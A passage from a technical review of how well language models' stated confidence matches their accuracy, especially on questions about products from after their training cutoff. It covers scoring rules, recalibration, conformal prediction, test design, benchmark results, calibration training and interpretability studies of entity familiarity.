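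As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but can ruin calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that when they trained P(IK) on trivia alone, the ranking carried over to arithmetic but the confidence values didn't. The AUROC on arithmetic was 0.93, close to the 0.99 from training on arithmetic as well, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.194 instead of 0.042.

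The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected score comes from reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability *a* of being right and the model reports *q*. The expected score is

*a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*² = *a*(1 − *a*) + (*q* − *a*)²

The *a*(1 − *a*) part depends only on *a*, the chance that the answer is right, so the model's reported confidence *q* doesn't affect it. The other part is zero when *q* equals *a* and grows as *q* moves away from *a* in either direction. For a denial with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

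The rule has to square the difference between confidence and result. If it used the plain difference, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% confidence but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

A proper scoring rule affects a model's behaviour only if developers train the model on it, and even then it may not work fully. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracted the Brier penalty. Calibration error fell, but AUROC didn't improve. Honest reporting would have earned the highest reward, but a model trained this way learns only from the confidence numbers it produces, and this one almost never produced low ones.

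### The same confidence for every answer

*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ECE can be zero while AUROC is 0.5. This happens whenever a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, and every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

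Suppose a test has 200 questions about whether something exists. The model correctly answers 152 of the 160 questions about the period before its cutoff and 10 of the 40 about the period after it. Its overall accuracy is 81%, and it states its confidence as 81% on every question.

| | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 160 | 95% | 81% | 14 points too low | 0.067 |
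| After the cutoff | 40 | 25% | 81% | 56 points too high | 0.501 |
| All | 200 | 81% | 81% | 0 | 0.154 |

When questions from before and after the cutoff are pooled, the calibration error is zero, even though the model's 81% confidence is wrong in both periods. On post-cutoff questions, its Brier score is 0.501, about twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The pooled score of 0.154 obscures this. The zero calibration error also depends on the mix of questions. If half of users' questions are about post-cutoff things, accuracy drops to 60% and the same 81% confidence is 21 points too high.

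Now suppose the model could tell the periods apart, and its stated confidence was 95% before the cutoff and 25% after it. Calibration error would be zero in each period, the pooled Brier score would fall to about 0.076, and the pooled AUROC would rise to 0.86. But AUROC within each period would still be 0.5, because all of the apparent discrimination would come from the date. A customer asking about several new phones would get the same 25% for each.

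An accuracy of 25% on yes-or-no questions is worse than chance, but the mix of real and invented items can explain it. If 30 of the 40 post-cutoff items are real and 10 are invented, a model that denies that any of them exist gets 10 right. With 10 real items and 30 invented ones, the same model would score 75%, so neither score measures how well it can tell real items from invented ones.

Real confidence scores can come close to this extreme. Ghosh and colleagues mapped models' verbal confidence labels to probabilities and compared them with agreement among sampled answers on 842 questions. The labels had a lower calibration error than agreement did (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Their calibration error was low largely because they stayed near the average accuracy of 28%, and agreement was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

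### Recalibration and its limits

If a model's 95% answers are right only 81% of the time, a developer can correct the number afterwards. Recalibration takes a set of held-out questions with known answers and fits a function that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. Temperature scaling, the simplest version, has one adjustable number, *T*:

new confidence = σ(logit(*c*) / *T*)

Here logit(*c*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and σ converts the result back into a probability. With *T* = 2, 95% becomes 81% and 50% stays at 50%. Platt scaling also allows a shift up or down, and isotonic regression fits a step function of any shape that never decreases. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were often enough for a substantial improvement.

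None of these methods can make a constant confidence informative. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that applying a strictly increasing function to the confidence scores keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

The correction is also valid only for questions like those it was fitted on. In the 200-question example, a developer who used only the 160 older questions would raise every "81%" to 95%. Stated confidence would then match accuracy on questions from before the cutoff, but the gap on later ones would widen from 56 points to 70. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and Dillon, 2019), a comparison of uncertainty methods in machine learning, concluded that traditional recalibration falls short when the data change.

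Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can close the gap without labels for the new questions or further assumptions. Suppose a model gives the same answers to the same new questions in two possible worlds, but 25% of the answers are right in one world and 75% in the other. A developer who has labels only for old questions sees identical data in both worlds and must choose the same confidence, which will be at least 25 points off in one of them. A model's denials that new phones exist are a good example, because its weights are the same whether or not the manufacturer shipped the phones.

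They also applied recalibration functions fitted on one subject to another, using eight subjects such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, for models that judged whether other models' answers were correct. Platt scaling fitted on one subject made the Brier score worse on another in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled questions from the new subject made it worse in 9%. The percentages may differ for a change of date rather than subject, but the proof covers both.

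The practical remedy is to label some post-cutoff questions and use them to correct the model's stated confidence. This can fix calibration without making the model better at telling which new things are real. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports this pattern for unfamiliar subjects, where about 100 labels restored calibration but not the lost discrimination. In the example, the remedy would replace "81%" with "25%" for every post-cutoff answer. The correction would have to be repeated as the share of real items among users' questions changed.

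### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single confidence value with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the Halden question, the set could be "exists", "does not exist" or both, and including both is equivalent to abstaining. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which scores each calibration question by how badly the model's output fits the right answer.

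With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If the new question is drawn the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally probable.

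Questions from after the cutoff break that requirement if all the calibration questions come from before it. Suppose the model in the example gives 81% to its own answer and 19% to the opposite one. Calibrating on the 160 older questions at a 90% target produces a set that contains only the model's own answer. That set contains the correct answer 95% of the time before the cutoff and 25% of the time after it. Calibrating on all 200 questions produces a set with both answers every time, which always includes the correct answer but doesn't help a reader choose between the two.

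Barber and colleagues show how to limit the loss by giving more weight to calibration data that resemble the new case. On Australian electricity records, the standard method fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method stayed close to it. Weighting suits gradual change, but it can't help much when every calibration question predates the cutoff, because none of them resemble the new case.

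The guarantee can fail if a model's settings change after calibration, even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small models under one combination of numerical precision and temperature, which controls how spread out the model's probabilities are, and ran them under another. In one comparison with a 90% target, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched and 64% of the time when they differed. A developer who lowers a chatbot's numerical precision to save memory may need to calibrate it again.

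### How to test claims about existence

A sound test needs real and invented names from both sides of the cutoff, in the same style:

| | Before the measured cutoff | After the measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Halden 3 | Halden 5 |
| Invented | Halden 3 Mini | Halden 5 Mini |

If only the real phones had plain numbers in their names, a model could score well by recognising the style. The real and invented phones should also match in prominence. Each invented phone needs a date, which the question can supply, as in "Did a Halden 5 Mini come out in October 2026?" Questions about real phones then need the same wording, so that the date doesn't give the answer away.

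Testers should divide items into those before and after the cutoff measured for the same kind of fact, and put items from the months when the model's knowledge is fading in a separate group. They should turn web search off and record the settings and the system prompt, including any date it contains.

For each name, testers should record whether the model denied it, affirmed it or abstained, and never count abstentions as denials. They should also ask for the probability that the thing exists, in at least two wordings, and decide in advance how to score refusals to give a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal on a four-option question as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. The equivalent for a yes-or-no question is 50%.

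Denial, affirmation and abstention rates should be reported separately for all four groups, since the likelihood ratio of a denial depends on the rates for real and invented names in the same period. AUROC should compare real with invented names within a period, and calibration error and the Brier score should also be reported separately for each period. Pooled figures should only be reported in addition to these.

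Small samples give imprecise estimates. With 40 questions, an accuracy of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between denial rates of 85% for invented names and 80% for real ones, a study needs about 900 names in each group, at the usual 5% significance level.

The answer key needs as much care as the sample. When Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. Some confident right answers had been marked wrong, which made the model look overconfident. An out-of-date key would have the same effect when a model correctly said that a new product exists.

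Another check is to run the same names on an older and a newer model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with saved versions of three open models, and separates out the questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. Reusing an earlier version's confidence for the later ones still gave an AUROC above 0.8 on the full set of questions, because most answers had not changed between right and wrong. On the questions where they had changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. For testing claims about existence, the useful names are those that postdate the older model's cutoff but not the newer one's. Both models are given the same name, so its style can't explain a difference in their confidence. If both are equally sure about the Halden 5, their confidence doesn't depend on whether the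 phone was in the training text.

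## What calibration tests have found

Most published calibration tests use questions about settled facts. They generally find that models are too confident on hard questions, but their estimates of the size of the error vary widely.

### Private questions and a human volunteer

ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that the first author wrote and kept private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions needed exact calculation, a quarter needed a mental picture of moving objects, and a quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Each model went through the whole set three times, giving an answer and a probability for each question.

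A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, did worst with 0.367. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, is not the best calibrated. However, the top two Brier scores are tied to three decimal places, and a Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it can't cleanly separate accuracy from calibration.

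The human result is better evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ. A volunteer with web access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, 12 percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105 (lower is better). If each had given every answer the same confidence, equal to their overall accuracy, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying their confidence cut the volunteer's score by half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter.

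Most models handled the unknowable questions well, usually stating about 25% confidence. This was slightly too low, because their guesses were right more often than that. The kiosk's colour in April 2026 is a post-cutoff fact for Claude Opus 4.6, so a model can be suitably unsure about such facts. But the kiosk question is obviously obscure and offers four colours, whereas a question about the Halden 5 looks like any other product question, and a model can always answer that there is no such phone.

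### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and answered 79% of questions correctly. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, where average accuracy was 59%. On the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

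These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which they could change difficulty alone. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability. Models stated an average of 34% for the 1-year margin, when the true probability was about 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92%.

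Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes too little with difficulty. From the easiest to the hardest margin in LifeEval, the true probability fell by 82 points but stated confidence fell by only 46, so confidence was too low at the easiest margin and too high at the hardest.

The researchers also calculated the slope at which overconfidence grows with difficulty. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means its confidence fully reflects difficulty, and a slope of 1 means its confidence does not change with difficulty. Five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, averaged 0.17, and six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1. Its stated confidence averaged 80%, but its guesses had a 53% chance of being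 right.

A post-cutoff question is very hard for a model without search, but the question's wording may not show that. LifeEval stated the margin in the prompt, and the models still adjusted their confidence too little.

### The same models on a harder exam

Calibration errors are much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists each model's accuracy and calibration error, which is calculated by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. When the exam came out, models typically got less than 10% right, with errors above 80 points. The top model now gets 54.8% right, with an error of 39. The next two get 46.5% and 46.4% right, but their errors are 20 and 51. This is stronger evidence than the tie between Claude and Gemini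 that equally accurate models can differ in calibration. Scale lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1%, without a calibration error.

Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces some of Scale's results from February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
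| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

The first two models did best on the 200 private questions. Their errors are so much larger here partly because the organisers considered a question only if several leading models of the time failed it. This removed questions that those models answered confidently and correctly, so those models were bound to look overconfident, as will later models that share their mistakes.

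Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited in Wikipedia's article, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers have since corrected many questions.

On easy trivia, recent models do far better. Meyer and colleagues put 99 questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and found calibration errors of 3 and 5 points, respectively. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, so both models nearly always gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. These figures are rough because each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers. The researchers also had DeepSeek write short biographies and attach a confidence to each claim. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83%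 for the five that it contradicted. A reader who checked only claims below 80% confidence would probably miss some of the false ones.

Leading models' accuracy is around 50% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that in the original SimpleQA study, every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. It recommends that developers report calibration alongside accuracy as standard.

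A few results go against the general pattern. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied conversations in which a user tries to change the model's answer. Stated confidence averaged 28% when accuracy was 59%. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance, while token probabilities and P(True) both reached about 0.85 on the same answers. After the user tried to change the model's answer, the order reversed, with stated confidence at 0.73 and token probabilities at 0.63. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure of confidence and the point in the conversation.

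### What changes the number

The answer that a tester proposes can change a model's stated confidence, as rewording the request did in earlier examples. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) adds up the confidence that Qwen3-8B gives to a set of candidate answers to the same trivia question. The total tended to be higher on questions that the model got wrong, which suggests that it accepts claims more readily when it knows little about the subject. If that holds for questions about existence, a model might agree with one user that the Halden 5 exists and with another that it doesn't. Testers could check by asking for the probability of each claim separately and seeing whether the two add up to 100%.

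A date in the system prompt also affects calibration, but not by much. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions that don't depend on time, changing only the stated date to cover every day of 2024. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error typically varied by about 2.6% in relative terms, so an error of 10 points would move by roughly a quarter of a point. Rewording the instructions had a slightly larger effect than changing the date, and no date was consistently better than another. The paper measured confidence from token probabilities. The effect could be much larger on questions about recent products, where the answer depends on the date.

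The timing of the request for a confidence number makes a bigger difference. *CALIBER* (2026), which presents a method for training models to state confidence both before and after reasoning, explains that the earlier number estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, while the later one estimates the chance that its particular answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 samples per subject and found that the later number was usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gain was largest in mathematics and smaller for factual recall, where a model has less to work out.

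However, reasoning doesn't remove models' confidence in invented facts. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the answers classified as hallucinations had the highest average confidence, 84% before reasoning and 76% after. Confidence was lowest when the error was a failure of reasoning. This suggests that models' confidence partly reflects a problem's difficulty, even when they can't solve it, but it may not reflect that they lack a fact.

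Reasoning models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated. On LifeEval, their average calibration error was 4 points, compared with 15 for the chat models, but that comparison mixes models of different ages and sizes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

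The evidence about training on human preferences is weaker. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, which Michael and colleagues suggest may raise stated confidence if raters prefer an assured tone. They didn't test this, but cite 2023 work by Tian and colleagues. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) cites the same work for a more favourable finding, that the confidence preference-trained models state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. Both could be true, since preference training may distort token probabilities even more than it distorts stated confidence.

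### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, a training method called RLCR. The model earns one point for a right answer and loses the Brier penalty on its stated confidence, so a wrong answer at 90% confidence loses 0.81 points and one at 20% loses 0.04. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems in their September 2026 work on the pitfalls of stated confidence.

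Before training, the model almost never stated low confidence. The researchers prove that the training signal for any confidence value is proportional to how often the model states that value. A model that says "95%" nearly every time will therefore change very slowly, even if 95% is badly wrong.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra training stage before RLCR. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each answer's target confidence was the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples at each target value so that it practiced stating low confidence.

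The table shows results on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions, including trivia. The training used only mathematics.

| Training | Calibration error, maths (points) | Calibration error, general (points) | AUROC, maths | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34 | 47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 14 | 31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
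| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 9 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

AUROC stayed flat in the RLCR training curves but was higher in these final tests, so the method may improve discrimination more than the curves suggest. The hard-easy effect persisted after RLCR training. The model's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

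Even after both stages, calibration error was twice as large on general questions as on mathematics, and discrimination on general questions improved only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.71. Post-cutoff questions could differ from the training problems even more than trivia does, and none of the 16 sets separates questions by date.

Cacioli's experiment shows that this kind of training can fail. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its trivia answers, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Cacioli trained the model's stated confidence to match the share of ten sampled answers that were correct but, following a preregistered plan, used only questions whose most common answer was correct. That removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, and AUROC fell to 0.51.

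Cacioli then repeated the training with the removed questions put back, and AUROC rose to 0.77. The model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones but was not accurate as a probability. Accuracy on the trivia also fell from 57% to 50%. Cacioli calls the results of this second training run exploratory because it was not part of the registered plan.

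*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar change in Llama 3 8B. Before calibration training, the model expressed high confidence in many of its wrong answers, as it did in its right ones. Training lowered its confidence in wrong answers rather than in all answers. A developer could apply the same idea to names that appear after a model's cutoff, but the training set would need real new products as well as invented ones.

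### Questions about the future

Forecasting tests come closest to measuring calibration on post-cutoff facts. Researchers choose questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, that the market settled after the models' training cutoffs. The models can't have memorised the outcomes, and the settlements give clear answers to check the forecasts against.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the US exchange Kalshi that closed after 1 October 2025. The paper reports calibration errors from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 40 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning made calibration worse. But the prompt asked each model for its confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. All but one of its 300 numbers were 50% or higher. If they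 had been probabilities of "yes", GPT-5.2 would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40% of questions, the share that resolved "yes", but it was right on 65%.

The paper also gives each model's average confidence, counted from 50% upwards whichever answer the number favours. Comparing it with accuracy avoids most of this problem:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Excess (points) | Wrong when over 90% sure |
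|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 5 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 9 | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 67% | 79% | 12 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 15 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 16 | 32% |

All five models were still overconfident, but by much less than the published errors suggest, and GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. The three models the paper describes as using enhanced or extended reasoning were the most overconfident. They also come from three different developers, so reasoning may not be the cause. Reasoning can expose a calculation mistake but can't supply news from after the cutoff. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, so none of the models knew much about these events.

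*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also found overconfidence, mainly about events to which models gave high probabilities. OpenAI's o3 was close to calibrated when researchers asked it for a prediction directly, but not when they asked for it as a story.

### Does calibration survive the cutoff?

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) splits 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket into those resolved by the end of 2024 and those resolved after June 2025. Models' Brier scores (lower is better) were slightly worse on the older questions, though they should have been much better if the models remembered outcomes from before their cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.211 on the older questions and 0.183 on the newer ones, and the other three Claude models also scored better on the newer questions.

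This doesn't show that calibration carries over. According to the paper's list of cutoffs, the newer group of questions includes events from before the cutoffs of three of the four Claude models, and only Opus 4.1's cutoff, in March 2025, falls clearly between the groups. The two Qwen models are a useful control because, according to the paper, both groups come after their October 2023 cutoff. Their scores also improved, by 0.02 and 0.03, about as much as Opus 4.1's, so the newer questions were probably just easier to forecast.

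Scores on older questions were poor, even though the models could have read about many of the outcomes. Opus 4.1 scored 0.211, not much better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Many market questions concern minor events that leave little trace in training text, which may explain the poor scores. The prompt may also have led the model to forecast when it could have recalled the answer. Whatever the reason, a test in which models rarely use their memory of older events can't show how their confidence changes when they have no such memory.

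Li and colleagues did find a change among prominent events. For every Claude model, heavily traded questions were no harder than lightly traded ones in the older group but were harder in the newer group. Memory of well-covered news would produce this pattern, but some of it must come from the questions themselves, because the larger Qwen model showed it too, and that model's training cutoff doesn't fall between the two groups.

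The date also matters when researchers compare a model with people. A prediction market's final price reflects news up to the moment the question closes, but a model without search has no access to news from after its training cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each of 15 models with the market price on that model's cutoff date.

### An open outcome and a missed one

A forecasting question makes it clear that the outcome is uncertain. A model asked "Will a Halden 5 come out by November 2026?" may consider how often the company releases phones and answer something like 70%. It may treat "Is there a Halden 5?" as a request to look something up and, if it finds nothing, answer "no" with 95% confidence.

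Yet if the model is told that it is now November and has no search, it has the same evidence for both questions. The phone exists if the company has released it by now, so the model's probability that the Halden 5 exists should equal its forecast. Any large difference is an error, and a tester can detect it without knowing whether the phone is real. A model that forecasts a 70% chance of release and then gives a 5% chance that the phone exists has treated the end of its training data as the present day.

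Good calibration on forecasts therefore shows only that a model can handle outcomes presented as open, not that it will account for events that have already happened but are missing from its training data. Forecasting tests also have a different mix of outcomes from customers' questions. Most of Nel's questions resolved "no", so a habit of denying things lowered scores only slightly, whereas most products that customers ask about are real.

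None of these studies scores a model's stated confidence that something exists and compares the results before and after its cutoff. Davidson and colleagues came closest. They asked models how real a name seemed, and the models' scores barely separated real names of 2026 from invented ones. This test measured discrimination rather than calibration, so none of this work gives an error rate for a statement like "95% sure that there is no Halden 5". The studies do suggest that such statements are overconfident, because models' confidence falls too little as questions get harder, and a model may not detect what makes a post-cutoff question hard.

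### How readers take the number

The errors in Nel's results are large enough to mislead readers who take stated confidence literally. Someone who reads "over 90% sure" expects fewer than one answer in ten to be wrong, but the five models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Meyer and colleagues warn that a precise number can make people trust an answer too much, as do Li and colleagues for finance and policy. Both warnings are plausible, but neither study measured readers' reactions.

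Calibration tests also tend to leave out answers without a number, which are the kind people see most often. In Michael and colleagues' study, models replied "maybe" or "I'm not sure" in 54 cases. The researchers thought these replies promising for users but dropped them because their registered plan had no rule for scoring them. The 88% average therefore covers only cases where a model gave a number when asked. Few people ask for one in ordinary use. The Halden customer sees only "there is no Halden 5" and can't tell whether the model would have given that claim a 60% or a 99% chance of being true.

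## What happens inside the model

Several internal processes could produce a model's statement that there is no Halden 5. The name may not have registered as familiar. The model may have rated the phone as more likely fictional than real. Or its weights may encode the end of the training data as the present, which would make the Halden 4 the newest phone in the range. Researchers have studied each process separately, mostly in small models with publicly available weights.

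A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a name is real. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers can change the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether the answer changes. They usually do this by adding a fixed pattern, called a direction.

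### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a familiarity signal in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. One feature was active mostly on known names of all four kinds, such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active mostly on unknown names, such as "20 Angry Men" and the invented player "Wilson Brown". The correlation with word probability was never above 0.07, so neither feature merely tracked how predictable the words were.

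Steering showed that the features affect answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and even one about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-name feature didn't reduce refusals. The added patterns were about twice as large as the activations they changed, so the features may have less effect in ordinary use.

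Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model say it lacks information is active by default. When the model is asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates a "known entities" feature that suppresses this circuit, and the model answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the feature, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

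The mechanism can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the name may still suppress the default, and the model makes something up. "Halden 5" could plausibly cause this error, because it is an unfamiliar phone from a familiar brand. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artefacts of the tools.

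Both studies explain why a model declines to answer or invents an answer, but not why it would deny that the thing exists. Ferrando and colleagues counted phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information" as refusals, but these are abstentions, not denials. In an appendix, they steered Gemma 2 2B with increasing strength and recorded its replies about Leo Barnhorst, a real player it doesn't know. Unsteered, the model said he was born in Berlin. With more steering, it said that it lacked real-time information, then that it couldn't find any information about him, and later that the user must mean "Leo Barnhart". It never said that there was no such player, but suggesting a similar name is close to telling the Halden customer that they must be thinking of the Halden 4.

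### Songs from after the cutoff

Ferrando and colleagues also ran a small test on the titles of 283 real songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' training cutoff.

| Share of the songs on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-name feature was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-name feature was active | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The models mostly registered the new songs as unfamiliar, as expected, but not consistently. In Gemma 2 2B, neither feature was active on at least 41% of the titles. The known-name feature was active on up to 22%, perhaps because song titles reuse common phrases and older titles. The researchers acknowledge that some titles may also have been in the training data.

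The test didn't include invented titles, so it can't show whether the signal separates new songs from songs that don't exist. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the two, so there is little reason to expect that the signal would. The researchers also didn't ask the models whether the songs existed.

A model's answer to a direct question about its knowledge can also conflict with the signal. When the researchers asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the Gemma 2 models leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name feature pushed them slightly further towards "yes".

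### From unfamiliarity to an answer

Later work confirms that models register unfamiliar names, but suggests that their response depends on how developers trained them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, separated real names from invented ones in all four model families.

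Only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, ever declined to answer. Qwen3-14B distinguished real names from invented ones but answered regardless, and even for the most popular tenth of the real names, only 16% of its answers were right. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise people's names, also found that some models often answered "unknown" while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. So the default of declining that Anthropic found in Claude isn't shared by all language models.

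In Gemma-4-12B, steering along the familiarity direction raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered it for unknown names from 73% to 0%. But among names that were already unfamiliar, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones the model would decline to answer about, while activations in later layers predicted this well. This is consistent with the model first registering that a name is unfamiliar and then, by a partly separate route, either declining or answering. A flat denial could arise at the later stage, though Brzezinka didn't study denials.

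Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. In the models with extra training on Polish, the score rose with the number of views of a name's Wikipedia page, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Brzezinka could compare two of the Polish models before and after the extra training, and the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. If the pattern for Polish writers also holds for phones, a phone released a month before the cutoff may be only faintly familiar to the model.

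The signal appears early in the model's processing. In the Pythia models, *Toward a Gricean Retreat* found that probes separated real from invented names best just before the middle layers. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* measured the same distinction in six ways. One of them works at the model's input, before the first layer, because the numbers that represent an unknown name there tend to be smaller. That cue would probably miss the Halden 5, because the model has seen the pieces of its name many times.

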